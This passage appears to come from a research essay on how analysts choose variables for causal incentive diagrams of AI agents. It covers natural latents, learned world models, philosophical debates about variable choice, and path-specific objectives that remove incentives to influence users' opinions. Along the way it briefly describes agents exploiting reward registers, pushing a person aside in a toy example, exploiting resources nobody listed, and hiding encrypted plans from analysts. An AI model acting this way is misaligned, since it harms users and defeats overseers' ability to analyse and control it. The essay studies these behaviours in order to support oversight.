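The natural latents of a system can also change with the agent's policy. Let $L$, $N_1$ and $N_2$ be independent fair bits. Part 1 of the data holds $L$ and $N_1$, and part 2 holds $L$ and $N_2$. The natural latent is $L$, the only thing the parts have in common. If the agent copies $N_1$ over $N_2$, both parts hold $L$ and $N_1$, and the natural latent becomes the pair $(L, N_1)$.

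| | Agent leaves the data alone | Agent copies |
|---|---|---|
| Part 1 | $L$, $N_1$ | $L$, $N_1$ |
| Part 2 | $L$, $N_2$ | $L$, $N_1$ |
| Natural latent | $L$ | $L$ and $N_1$ |

After the copying, $L$ no longer mediates between the parts, because they still share a bit once we know $L$. The natural latent is now the pair of $L$ and that bit.

Suppose the agent's utility is 1 if the second bits of the two parts match and 0 otherwise. Leaving the data alone gives an expected utility of 0.5, and copying gives 1. The agent therefore has an instrumental control incentive on the second bit of part 2. An analyst who learned the latents before the agent started copying would have a node only for $L$. The decision doesn't affect $L$, so the path criterion would not reveal the incentive.

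Learning the latents afterwards isn't enough either. The incentive formula uses the value the new latent would have had if the agent had left the data alone. If we read the latent from part 1, its second bit would still be $N_1$, so undoing the agent's effect changes nothing and there seems to be no incentive. If we read it from part 2, the second bit would be $N_2$, and the expected utility falls to 0.5. The two readings agree while the agent copies, which is why the variable was redundant, but the formula compares the copying policy with one under which they can differ.

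Pooling data from both policies can leave the analyst with no good latent for the second bits. If the agent copies 80% of the time, the second bits match 90% of the time. This is the same as the two-sensor case, where every candidate latent had a large error.

An agent can unintentionally have the same effect on a larger scale. A summary that nobody needs becomes useful for predicting distant events once influential agents start to act on it. For example, a platform's internal "engagement score" might describe little outside one database until advertisers, writers and recommenders start responding to it.

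### Latents that hold under many policies

One reply is to require stability. Take a class of policies, and accept a latent $\Lambda$ only if it meets the conditions under every policy $\pi$ in the class:

$$H_\pi(\Lambda \mid X_1) \le \varepsilon, \qquad H_\pi(\Lambda \mid X_2) \le \varepsilon, \qquad I_\pi(X_1; X_2 \mid \Lambda) \le \varepsilon.$$

The first two conditions make the latent redundant, and the third makes it mediate between the parts. Each part should also determine the latent by the same function even when the policy changes, so that the variable keeps its meaning.

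Stability doesn't exclude everything an agent can influence. Temperature, for example, could pass this test. A thermostat's policy changes how hot a gas is, but as long as the gas has time to settle, every chunk still has the same temperature. An analyst could then ask whether the thermostat has an incentive to control that temperature.

But no latent passes exactly in the copying example. When the agent leaves the data alone, a redundant latent can only be a function of $L$. When it copies, a mediator must also contain $N_1$. More generally, latents fail the test whenever the agent can change which parts of the world depend on each other, by copying information, destroying it or opening a new channel. These are among the actions a safety analyst would most want to cover. The failure is still informative, because an analyst who tried both policies would notice that $L$ no longer mediates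 when the agent copies.

Another reply is to learn separate latents for each policy and give every reading its own node. Here the nodes would be $L$, the second bit of part 1, and the second bit of part 2. A path runs from the decision through the second bit of part 2 to the utility, so the path criterion gives the right answer.

I think this works better for incentive analysis, but the analyst gives up much of what made natural latents attractive. The nodes are now individual records, which another observer may have no reason to use. The analyst also needs data from the copying policy, so the problem returns if an agent discovers copying after deployment.

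### Criticisms from 2023 and what the theorem settled

Nate Soares, an AI alignment researcher, reviewed Wentworth's work in 2023. He shared the hope that even a superintelligence might have to use concepts such as "window", or something equivalent, but found that Wentworth's mathematics didn't show this. Energy is an example of such a concept. Without simulating a whole gas almost perfectly, nobody can predict the velocity of one of its particles a long time from now better than by using a standard distribution that depends on the energy. Even a superintelligence would therefore have to use energy or something equivalent.

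Wentworth had a theorem about the information that survives when someone repeatedly forgets one variable and guesses it again from the rest. Soares found that it applied only to infinitely many variables, and that the infinite case could differ from the limit of the finite ones. This matters here because there are only finitely many windows. Chan, Lang and Jenner made a similar point using a gear, whose speed of rotation matters to someone a few feet away but not to anyone in another galaxy.

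Soares also objected that another theorem assumed a small summary of the data exists, when the interesting question was why such summaries exist so often. Wentworth accepted that this was a large gap, and later said the finite case had turned out harder than expected.

The 2025 theorem resolves the complaint about infinity, since it applies to two finite parts of the data and bounds the error in bits. It doesn't show when small summaries exist, and it still assumes a given division into parts. It also doesn't address two of the reviewers' other criticisms, both of which matter for incentive diagrams.

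The first criticism concerns how a system stores information. Chan, Lang and Jenner give the example of a one-way permutation, a scrambling that is easy to compute and reversible in principle, but practically impossible to undo. In information-theoretic terms, the scrambled version contains all the original information. If agents kept encrypted copies of a plan in many places, the plan could be perfectly redundant and an analyst still couldn't read it. Wentworth agreed with this criticism.

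The other problem is that the theory doesn't separate concepts. A small patch of a spinning gear reveals both its speed and its temperature, and therefore any weighted sum of the two. The theory picks out all this shared information at once, without dividing it into speed and temperature. As with recovery in blocks, an analyst could get a verdict on the pair, but not on speed or temperature alone. Condensation doesn't help here, because it puts everything that the same set of patches reveals into one notebook.

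### Do different learners converge?

A natural latent is most useful if people and AI systems represent it. Wentworth and Lorell think their internal representations already converge a good deal in practice. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down its possible meanings before hearing it. Researchers find what look like human concepts inside neural networks, and engineers have had some success in merging separately trained networks. Wentworth and Lorell also cite *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* by Huh and colleagues (2024) as a sign that modern networks largely arrive at common internal representations.

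The older evidence that Chan, Lang and Jenner collected is more mixed. Image-recognition networks often develop similar circuits and learn to classify examples in a similar order, and the game-playing system AlphaZero acquired human chess concepts. But in 2015, Li, Yosinski and colleagues found that some features appeared in one network and not in others. In 2019, McCoy, Min and Linzen found that different training runs of the language model BERT generalised differently to new tasks. In 2023, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda trained networks to compose elements of a mathematical group. The networks learned different representations in different orders, even with the same architecture and the same order of training data.

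Animal brains show a similar mixture. Fruit flies, pigeons, turtles and macaques all have neurons that respond to lines at a particular angle. These neurons form pinwheels in the visual cortex of only some species.

The result on group composition is the most direct evidence against strong convergence, because so little differed between the networks. But it comes from a small artificial task, and large networks trained on varied data may be more constrained in what they learn. Soares expected that a definition loose enough to include windows would admit a great many natural abstractions, and that a mind's architecture, training and goals would determine which it used.

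Even strong similarity between networks wouldn't show that they use the same variables. Suppose one network represents each post by its quality and its effect on opinion, and another represents it by the same pair rotated by 45 degrees. Rotation preserves distance, so the two networks would score perfectly on a test that compares the distances between posts. But each of the second network's variables mixes quality with effect on opinion. If an analyst used those variables as nodes, an agent that gains only from quality would seem to have an incentive on both.

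A recent proof of convergence has this limitation. In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) study a training method that gives related observations similar representations while keeping the overall distribution of representations close to Gaussian. They prove that the method recovers the world's hidden variables up to a linear transformation, even when the observations depend on those variables nonlinearly. The result covers a broad class of worlds in which the variables change over time by fixed rules plus noise.

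Two networks that met these conditions would learn the same variables up to a linear transformation, which is a strong form of convergence. But each learned variable could be a weighted sum of several real ones. The rules also have to stay fixed, and they may change if an agent in that world changes its policy.

### What a capable agent must have learned

Another way to find the variables is to look at the agent, since an agent that is good at its job presumably knows which parts of its environment matter. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a version of this. It shows that any agent that can adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it, in the sense that an observer could reconstruct the model from the agent's policies.

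The changes are interventions that alter a variable by a fixed rule, such as setting it to a constant, adding 2 to it or swapping yes and no. They also include random mixtures of these interventions. An agent counts as adapting if its regret, the gap between its expected utility and the best possible, stays below some limit after every change.

The proof looks for mixtures at which the agent's best decision switches. In an invented example, an agent guesses whether $Y$ is 0 or 1 and earns 1 for a correct guess. Left alone, $Y$ is 1 with an unknown probability $p$, which is more than a half. An experimenter forces $Y$ to 0 with probability $q$ and leaves it alone otherwise, so the chance of a 1 is $(1-q)p$. An optimal agent switches its guess from 1 to 0 when this chance falls below a half. If the switch comes at $q = 0.375$, then

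$$p = \frac{1}{2(1 - 0.375)} = 0.8.$$

The experimenter can find arrows in the same way. Suppose the switch comes at 0.375 when she sets another variable $X$ to 1, and at about 0.167 when she sets $X$ to 0. The chance that $Y$ is 1 is 0.8 in the first case and 0.6 in the second, so $X$ affects $Y$. If $Y$ affected $X$ instead, setting $X$ would not change where the switch comes.

If the agent isn't optimal, the switch may come slightly early or late. With a regret of up to 0.05, the estimate of 0.8 could range from about 0.76 to 0.84. Richens and Everitt prove that the error grows in proportion to the regret when the regret is small, though the reconstructed graph may leave out weak arrows. They also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find low-regret policies. In simulations, they reconstructed models of randomly generated environments with two hidden yes-or-no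 variables.

For almost all environments that meet the assumptions, the reconstruction covers every variable that affects utility. This is encouraging for incentive analysis, because an agent can't have an instrumental control incentive on any other variable. But the theorem assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect utility through the environment. A weather forecaster's prediction, for example, doesn't change the weather. By the path criterion, an agent in such a task has no instrumental control incentive on any environment variable, so the theorem doesn't cover any case in which the analysis would find one.

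It also takes the variables as given. Richens and Everitt assume that some set of variables describes the environment and includes all common causes. They note that such a set always exists, but the proof doesn't find it, and the experimenter has to know the variables to intervene on them. They mention that interventions don't naturally represent a shift in the set of variables itself. An analyst has to worry about that shift in an open-ended environment.

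### Agents that act on their environment

*General agents contain world models* (2025) covers agents whose actions do change the environment. These agents can pursue many different goals, each of which may take several steps. If such an agent has low regret on a varied enough set of simple goals, an observer who knows its policy and its goals can recover a predictive model of the environment.

An agent's choices can reveal a probability. Suppose pressing a button opens a door 70% of the time, and the observer doesn't know this. The observer asks the agent to press the button ten times and to bet beforehand that the door will open either more than $r$ times or at most $r$ times. A capable agent bets on "more than $r$" when $r$ is 6, because the chance of more than six openings is about 65%, and on "at most $r$" when $r$ is 7, because the chance of at most seven is about 62%. From this change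 in bets, the observer can infer that the door opens roughly seven times in ten. A longer series of presses would give a better estimate.

The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent sees the full state of the environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes this assumption. It also shows that the result holds for less general agents, since the proof needs only goals made up of two subgoals. Both changes bring the result closer to real AI systems.

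The recovered model still isn't an incentive diagram. In the 2025 setting, the states are given in advance, and the model consists of the probabilities of moving between them under each action. It doesn't specify how to divide a state into variables, and that division can change the conclusion of the incentive analysis.

Suppose a state consists of two bits, $a$ and $b$. The agent can flip $a$, and its utility is $b$, which is always 1. No path runs from the decision to the utility, so there is no incentive. The same states, with the same transitions, can also be described by $a$ and $c$, where $c$ is 1 if $a$ and $b$ differ. Flipping $a$ then also flips $c$, and the utility is 1 exactly when $a$ and $c$ differ. Paths now run from the decision through both variables to the utility. The formula also gives an incentive, because changing $a$ while holding $c$ fixed reduces the utility from 1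 to 0.

### Reading the variables from the agent

An analyst could instead look for variables inside the agent. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that a world model needs to capture only the properties relevant to its purpose. An agent that exploits a reward register has to track it in some form, even if it is recorded nowhere else. The agent's internal variables may therefore include ones that the redundancy condition leaves out.

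Natural latents could then help to match the agent's variables with human ones. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* presents them as a way to connect the internals of a neural network to a person's model of the world. It adds that the things people value are hidden variables in their models, not low-level states of the universe. An analyst who worries about a user's opinion, for example, is worrying about such a variable.

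The translation theorem supports part of this plan. If "the user's opinion" is a natural latent in the analyst's model, and the agent's hidden variables mediate between the same parts of the data, then the agent's variables determine the user's opinion, so the analyst could in principle look for a representation of that opinion in the network. But the theorem does not guarantee that every variable the agent has corresponds to something in the analyst's model. The agent may have some that don't, so this approach is better for checking a known concern than for finding a new one.

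The analyst and the agent must also make the same predictions about those parts of the data. This assumption is reasonable for familiar behaviour, but least likely to hold when the agent has discovered something the analyst doesn't know, such as a new kind of post that makes users angry without making them anxious.

Timing is another difficulty, because an agent's internal variables don't exist until training produces them, and they may change if it keeps learning. An analyst could study an early version of the agent, but that version may not yet have a variable for something that only a more capable version could exploit.

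## Arguments that no division into variables is privileged

An analyst who recovers hidden variables, looks for natural latents or studies an agent's internal model can end up with several candidate sets of variables. Many philosophers would expect this, because they doubt that the world comes already divided into variables. Their doubt can take at least three forms:

- No unique division: several sets of variables describe a system equally well.
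- No better or worse divisions: any set of variables is as good as any other.
- No division fixed in advance: nobody can state the right variables before the system has developed.

If no division into variables were better than any other, an algorithm for learning variables would have no basis for choosing one, and any incentive verdict based on its output would be arbitrary. The claim that there is no uniquely best division is much weaker. An analyst can accept several good sets of variables if they all give the same verdict, or if one of them suits the purpose of the analysis better. If no division can be fixed in advance, learned variables may describe a system well today, but nobody can guarantee before deployment that they will cover what an agent does later.

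### Rival theories with the same predictions

In 1975 the philosopher W. V. O. Quine asked whether every scientific theory has a rival that agrees with it about everything observable but contradicts it about what is hidden. The usual reason for thinking so is that theories explain observations in terms of things nobody observes, and different hidden things could produce the same observations. If so, no observation could show which hidden things are real.

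Some rival theories differ from the original only in wording, and Quine did not count these. His example, quoted in *Quine's Underdetermination Thesis* (Johannesson, 2022), is to exchange the words "electron" and "molecule" throughout a theory, which produces a theory that contradicts the original as written. Quine therefore required rivals that no redefinition of terms could reconcile, and he called it an open question whether every theory has one.

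Johannesson proves that all consistent theories do if they postulate infinitely many unobserved entities and have axioms that a computer could list. The proof does not cover an influence diagram with a handful of nodes.

But incentive verdicts can differ even between descriptions that Quine would count as the same theory. The earlier agent can flip only the bit $a$ and is rewarded for the bit $b$. It has an incentive on $a$ if the variables are $a$ and $c$, where $c$ records whether $a$ and $b$ differ, but not if the variables are $a$ and $b$. Quine's test treats these descriptions as two wordings of one theory, because we can define $c$ from $a$ and $b$, and $b$ from $a$ and $c$.

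The verdicts differ because "change $a$ and leave the other variable alone" means flipping only $a$ when the other variable is $b$, but flipping both $a$ and $b$ when it is $c$. No experiment can show which of these is the real change to $a$.

Wentworth and Lorell present natural latents as a partial answer to Quine. They want to know, for instance, what guarantees that a scientific concept will carry over to a new theory, the way Newtonian gravity survived as a special case of general relativity. By their translation theorem, if rival models make the same predictions and divide the data in the same way, each must contain any natural latent of the data. But the models can still differ in everything else, including which variables cause which.

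Quine's argument therefore supports the claim that there is no unique division, but not the claim that all divisions are equally good, because a set of variables that predicts badly isn't a rival in Quine's sense.

### Green and grue

In *Fact, Fiction and Forecast* (1955), the philosopher Nelson Goodman raised a problem about descriptions that agree only on the observations made so far, whereas the rival descriptions in Quine's argument agree on every possible observation. An object is "grue" if it is green and someone has observed it before now, or if it is blue and nobody has. Every observed emerald is green, and therefore also grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the next emerald should be green according to the first and blue according to the second.

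The definition of "grue" mentions a time, but the course notes *Goodman's new riddle of induction* explain why this isn't enough reason to reject it. An object is "bleen" if it is blue and observed before now, or green and not observed before now. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue if observed before now and bleen otherwise, so that definition would mention a time too. Each pair of words looks artificial to someone who grew up with the other.

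A learned variable could have the same defect. Suppose agitated users click more than calm ones, and let $V$ be 1 for a user who is agitated before deployment or calm after it. $V$ matches agitation perfectly in the training data, which all come from before deployment. An algorithm that learned $V$ and assumed its effect on clicks would stay the same would predict that calm users click more after deployment. The designers would then wrongly conclude that the recommender gets more clicks by calming its users than by agitating them.

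The translation theorem doesn't apply here, because it assumes that both models make the same predictions. A model with $V$ and a model with agitation make the same predictions on the training data but different predictions about what will happen later.

One popular reply relies on counterfactuals. As *Counterfactuals and Grue* describes it, an observed green emerald would still have been green if nobody had observed it, but it would not have been grue. Likewise, if engineers had deployed the recommender a day earlier, an agitated user would probably still have been agitated on that day, but $V$ would have been 0 instead of 1. Engineers can test the model's predictions by deploying the recommender to a small group first and checking whether agitated users in that group still click more. This test exposes variables that depend on the deployment date, but not those that depend on a condition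 the engineers never vary.

### Can interventions rule out grue-like variables?

Peter Spirtes showed in 2007 that two different sets of variables can describe the same causal system equally well. In *Green and grue causal variables*, Eberhardt (2016) extends this result to linear structural equation models in general, and asks whether interventions or a preference for simpler causal systems could help us choose between such descriptions.

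The bits $a$, $b$ and $c$ show what interventions can contribute. This time, suppose someone can change $b$ as well as $a$.

| Physical change | Variables that change in the $a$, $b$ description | Variables that change in the $a$, $c$ description |
|---|---|---|
| Flip $a$ only | $a$ | $a$ and $c$ |
| Flip $b$ only | $b$ | $c$ |
| Flip both $a$ and $b$ | $a$ and $b$ | $a$ |

Each description treats two of the possible changes as simple and one as compound, so the list of changes doesn't favour either description, but the actions someone can take do favour one. If a machine has one button that flips $a$ and another that flips $b$, the $a$, $b$ description is simpler because each button changes one variable. If one button flips $b$ alone and the other flips both $a$ and $b$, the $a$, $c$ description is simpler for the same reason.

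Interventions can therefore make one description better than another, but only for a given set of actions. If an agent finds a way to flip both bits at once, a different description may become better. This is a reason to prefer variables that suit the agent's actions, as Cohen's work on robots does, and to reconsider those variables when the agent finds new actions.

Goodman still thought some categories were better than others. In a *Partisan Review* essay (1984), he wrote that valid induction needs "right categorization", and that the wrong categories make an inference invalid even if its conclusion is true. In his 1955 book, he preferred words such as "green" because people had already used them in many predictions. This standard is little help with a newly learned variable, which has no such history. Engineers would have to build one by testing the variable's predictions in many different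 conditions.

### The ugly duckling

The strongest argument that no division is better than another comes from the physicist Satosi Watanabe. In *Epistemological Relativity* (1986), he proves a general theorem that covers both "grue" and his earlier theorem of the ugly duckling. According to the earlier theorem, an ugly duckling and a swan are as similar as two swans, unless we treat some properties as more important than others.

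Each value of a variable groups many detailed states together. For example, "the user is calm" covers a huge number of server logs. If every pair of logs were equally similar, there would be no reason to group some of them together and leave others out.

Blumson, in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, sets out the argument in three premises:

1. Any two distinguishable things satisfy the same number of predicates in common as any other two, where a predicate is a description such as "is white".
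2. Every possible predicate corresponds to a property.
3. How similar two things are depends only on how many properties they share and how many they don't.

It follows that any two distinguishable things are as similar as any other two. Suppose only three birds exist: a white swan that hatched first, a white swan that hatched second, and a brown duckling that hatched third. If we count properties that belong to the same birds as one property, there are only eight properties.

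| Example of the property | Birds that have it |
|---|---|
| Is a horse | None |
| Hatched first | Swan 1 |
| Hatched second | Swan 2 |
| Hatched third | Duckling |
| Is white | Both swans |
| Did not hatch second | Swan 1 and duckling |
| Did not hatch first | Swan 2 and duckling |
| Is a bird | All three |

The two swans share two properties, being white and being a bird. Swan 1 and the duckling also share two, not hatching second and being a bird. In each pair, at least one of the two birds has six of the properties, so every pair shares a third of them. With $n$ distinguishable things, any two share $2^{n-2}$ properties, and each has another $2^{n-2}$ that the other lacks. The proportion they share is therefore always

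$$\frac{2^{n-2}}{2^{n-2}+2^{n-2}+2^{n-2}} = \frac{1}{3}.$$

Blumson argues that denying the second premise by recognising fewer properties often fails to avoid the conclusion. If we exclude properties that nothing has, we lose only "is a horse", and each pair still shares a third of the properties. If we keep only the most specific properties, such as "hatched first", no two birds share any, so all pairs are again equally similar. According to Blumson, David Armstrong's influential theory of properties has the same problem, because it implies that nothing has more than one property.

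Blumson instead rejects the third premise and gives more weight to properties that are natural or important. Suppose being white counts ten times as much as each of the other properties. The two swans then share 11 of the 15 units of weight, while each swan shares only 2 with the duckling. If "did not hatch second" had the extra weight, swan 1 would resemble the duckling more than it resembled the other swan.

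Watanabe's theorem therefore supports the claim that no division is better than another, but only if all properties count equally. Incentive analysis gives us a reason to weight them differently. An engineer could weight the difference between two states by how much it changes the reward an agent can obtain. This measure would pick out the rare flag that gives an agent its maximum reward, whereas a measure in bits can miss that flag. But the engineer would have to know what reward the agent could obtain in each state, including by actions nobody has tried.

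### Different purposes, different variables

If properties are weighted by importance, we have to ask whom they are important to. John Dupré (1981), a philosopher of biology, argued in *Natural Kinds and Biological Taxa* that there are many equally legitimate ways to classify living things. Organisms resemble one another in many ways, and sorting them by one resemblance can produce different groups than sorting them by another. Different people need to know about different resemblances, and in his view no single purpose takes priority over the rest.

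In the botany of the time, for example, onions and garlic belonged to the lily family. This grouping was useful to botanists, but cooks have good reason to keep garlic and garden lilies apart. Dupré called this view "promiscuous realism". It is realism because the resemblances exist whether or not anyone classifies by them.

James Woodward, a philosopher of science, makes a similar point about causal variables. Rice (2024), in *A Model-Based Approach to the Problem of Variable Choice*, quotes Woodward's view that we should judge criteria for choosing variables by whether they are an "effective means" to the aims of an inquiry. For someone who wants to represent and explain causes, Rice lists seven of Woodward's criteria:

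- It is clear what would happen if someone changed the variable.
- Changing it has unambiguous effects on the other variables of interest.
- Someone could, in principle, change it independently of the others.
- Once we know a variable's direct causes, it is independent of everything it doesn't affect.
- The causal relationships are as close to deterministic as possible.
- They stay the same when background conditions change.
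- The graph shows correctly which variables depend on which.

These criteria would reject the earlier learned variable "agitation", the sum of a user's anger and anxiety, because anger increases clicks and anxiety reduces them. But an engineer could discover this only by seeing posts that change anger and anxiety by different amounts.

Once an analyst has decided to look for causes, the system itself determines which variables meet the criteria, so choosing variables for a purpose doesn't make causal claims a matter of taste. But several sets of variables may meet the criteria, and the criteria can conflict. For example, adding detail may make the relationships more deterministic but make it harder to change one variable at a time.

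*High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'* (Franklin-Hall, 2016) argues that Woodward's 2003 theory of causal explanation puts too few constraints on variables, so it either gives no reason to prefer high-level explanations to detailed ones or selects explanations at too high a level. The seven criteria supply some constraints but don't specify how to trade one criterion off against another.

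Whether an intervention is well defined may depend on the question being asked. Dong proposes in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* that an intervention is well defined if the effect of interest is well defined and the intervention is a suitable way to identify it. By this standard, raising total cholesterol could be a poor intervention for studying heart disease but a good one for studying an outcome to which LDL and HDL contribute equally.

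Rice thinks Woodward's criteria are sound but too narrow, because scientists also build models for purposes other than explaining causes. Scientists can choose only from the variables that their measurements, data and techniques make available, a limit Rice calls the "tyranny of availability". The variables in a successful model are therefore the best available, but not necessarily the best possible. The same applies to learned variables, which can only be functions of the data an algorithm receives.

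### Patterns that are there anyway

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) offers a reply to anyone who concludes from these arguments that variables depend only on the observer. For Dennett, data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than a complete list of the data, even if nobody has noticed the pattern.

Suppose a picture has 1,000 squares in alternating black and white stripes, and a faulty printer has reversed some of them at random. Listing the colour of every square takes 1,000 bits. If the printer reversed 1% of the squares, we can instead describe the stripes and then specify the errors in about 81 bits. If it reversed 25%, specifying the errors takes about 811 bits, which is still fewer than 1,000. If it reversed 50%, specifying the errors takes about as many bits as listing every colour, and the pattern is lost.

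Dennett accepted that two people may find different patterns in the same data. One might accept more errors to get a simpler pattern, and both might still make money by betting on what comes next. Their purposes affect which pattern they use, but neither person can make a pattern appear in random noise.

This answers the claim that no division is better than another, while still allowing several good ones. However, a pattern that compresses data may be a poor causal variable because, like a natural latent, it doesn't show what causes what.

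Incentive analysis also has a narrower purpose than science in general. Analysts want to know whether an agent gains by influencing things people want to protect, such as a user's opinions or an off switch. They don't need variables that are best for every purpose, so they may be able to start from the things people want to protect and leave much of the world undivided.

### Protecting delicate state

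Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, divide the state of the environment into two parts, which they call delicate and robust. A part is delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for and an agent could easily do harm by deliberately influencing it. A person's political beliefs might be an example.

Farquhar and colleagues give five reasons why a suitable reward may be hard to specify:

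- There may be no ethical way to rank the outcomes, as with political views.
- A ranking may exist, but the designers may not be able to describe it reliably.
- The agent may be able to alter the mechanism that delivers the reward.
- The law may forbid the reward, as it might if an agent profited by moving a market price.
- The designers may want to keep roles separate, just as we may ask judges to apply the law without considering the political consequences.

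Their method leaves the environment as it is and changes what the agent gets credit for. Let $a$ be an action the agent is considering, $\bar a$ a default action, and $Z$ the delicate state. The agent's score for $a$ is, up to a constant,

$$U_{a,\,Z_{\bar a}},$$

the utility that $a$ would bring if the delicate state developed as it would have under the default action. This is the same kind of nested counterfactual as in the definition of an instrumental control incentive, but here the designers use it to train the agent. An agent that maximises this score has no instrumental control incentive on $Z$, because no change it makes to $Z$ can affect its score.

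In the original recommender example, suppose mood is the delicate state and apolitical posts are the default. Political posts then score only the 3 clicks they would get from calm users, while apolitical posts score 4, so the recommender shows apolitical posts.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate their method with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path gives a reward of 1 and a short path gives 10, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. An agent trained as if the person always stayed on the path takes the long one. If it accidentally knocks the person into the river, it then takes the short path, because it still responds to changes in the delicate state (the person's position) even though it has no reason to cause them.

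The designers also have to predict how the delicate state would have developed under the default action. They can simulate a policy they trust, use a rule for how the state normally changes, or assume that it stays as it was. The redesigned recommender in *Agent Incentives* is an example of the last option, because its reward is calculated from a frozen model of the user's preferences.

### What the method assumes

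The method needs much less than a complete list of variables, but the line between delicate variables and the rest has to be in the right place. Suppose a post shifts a user's opinion and mood by 1 each, and clicks equal the sum of the two shifts. If the designers mark only opinion as delicate, showing the post still scores 1 because of its effect on mood, while showing nothing scores 0. The recommender therefore shows the post, and the user's opinion shifts as a side effect.

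Marking too many variables as delicate is also a problem. If an algorithm can recover quality and opinion only as one block, the designers might mark the entire block as delicate. A recommender that earns clicks through quality would then have no incentive to provide it. Recovering variables in blocks is often enough to rule out an incentive, but it may be too coarse for this method.

Farquhar and colleagues admit that the method needs a causal graph and that in real settings "it is unclear how to carve up reality". Designers also have to at least partly observe the delicate state, which is hard when that state consists of beliefs. Experiments can't measure path-specific effects over more than one time step without further assumptions. A simulation can supply those assumptions, but someone has to choose its variables too.

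Removing the incentive is enough for safety only if side effects are unlikely to be harmful. Farquhar and colleagues call such a state stable and compare it to a puzzle box that opens easily under the right pressure but survives clumsy handling. In their simulation of a recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article, the method slowed the drift in users' preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy. It didn't stop the drift, because users became more interested in whatever they saw, even when the recommendations were random.

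Deciding what is delicate is also an ethical choice, as Farquhar and colleagues point out. An algorithm might help to measure a user's opinion, but it can't decide whether the opinion deserves protection. Different societies might choose to protect different things, as Dupré would expect. Once they have chosen, however, they don't get to decide whether the agent gains by influencing those things.

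### Possibilities that nobody can list

Purposes can help us choose among variables we have already thought of, but Longo, Montévil and Kauffman (2012), in *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere*, argue that in evolution nobody can think of all the variables in advance. Physicists normally begin with a fixed space of possibilities, such as all the positions and momenta some particles could have, and then look for laws of motion within it. According to Longo and colleagues, biologists can't do the same, because the features that matter in evolution come into existence as organisms find new functions for their parts.

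Longo and colleagues' standard example is the swim bladder, an organ that lets fish control their buoyancy. On their account, it developed from the lungs of early fish and also gave bacteria or worms a new place to live. The bladder made these organisms' way of life possible without causing them to evolve, a relation they call enablement. They conclude that no law can determine the course of evolution, because nobody could have listed all such functions and niches beforehand.

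Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) apply similar reasoning to AI in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*. Their argument has four main steps:

1. The uses of an object are indefinite in number, since they depend on the user's goals and on what else is available.
2. Uses have no natural order, and we can't deduce one from another. Knowing that an engine block powers a car doesn't tell us that it can crack a coconut.
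3. No algorithm can therefore list all the uses of an object.
4. An algorithm can work only with possibilities that someone has defined for it, so AI systems, unlike organisms, can't find and exploit truly new uses.

The fourth step is false for AI agents in 2026. Agents found and used the message board that METR described and the identifier in the drone simulator's software, although nobody had listed either as something for agents to use.

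A fixed set of basic parts doesn't imply a fixed set of uses, just as a fixed alphabet doesn't limit what people can write about. So the agents could still find new uses even if, as a defender could say, they only recombined actions and ideas from their training. Organisms also recombine what they have. The swim bladder, for example, developed from an existing organ. An agent doesn't need to deduce a new use from an old one, because it can experiment and keep what works.

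The third step is also weaker than it looks. A computer can easily list every finite string of letters, and that list includes a description of every use that anyone will ever put into words. Similarly, if a log contains only ten bits, there are 1,024 possible logs and $2^{1024}$ ways to sort them into two groups. This number is finite, though it has 309 digits, and the groupings include every yes-or-no variable an algorithm could compute from the log.

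A critic can make the same reply about evolution. If an organism is an arrangement of particles, a description such as "has a swim bladder" applies to some of the possible arrangements, and it did so before any fish existed. Longo and colleagues would answer that nothing in the physics gives a reason to single out those arrangements. That is a fair answer, but it means the difficulty is that nobody knows in advance which variables will matter, rather than that the variables are missing from every list. This is Watanabe's problem again, except that the right weights also change as organisms or agents discover new uses.

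The argument therefore supports the claim that nobody can fix the right division in advance, at least in practice. It doesn't show that all divisions are equally good, because once fish had swim bladders, biologists could identify them and study what they did. Likewise, once agents start using a message board, analysts can add it to an incentive diagram. Learning the variables repeatedly can keep the diagram up to date, but it can't guarantee before deployment that the diagram is complete.

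In practice, this limitation is mainly a problem for the people overseeing AI systems, although Roli and colleagues thought it would hold back the systems themselves. An analyst who wants a guarantee has to rule out every new use that would benefit an agent, while the agent needs to find only one.

Marking off delicate state makes the analyst's task easier, because designers can protect users' opinions without listing every way to influence them. If a recommender discovers a new way to influence opinions, the designers still compute its score as if opinions had developed as they would have under the default action, so changing them does not raise the score. This works only while the designers' measure of opinion still measures opinion and their simulation correctly predicts the other effects of the new method. Marking off delicate state also fails to protect anything that people learn to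 value only after an agent has damaged it.
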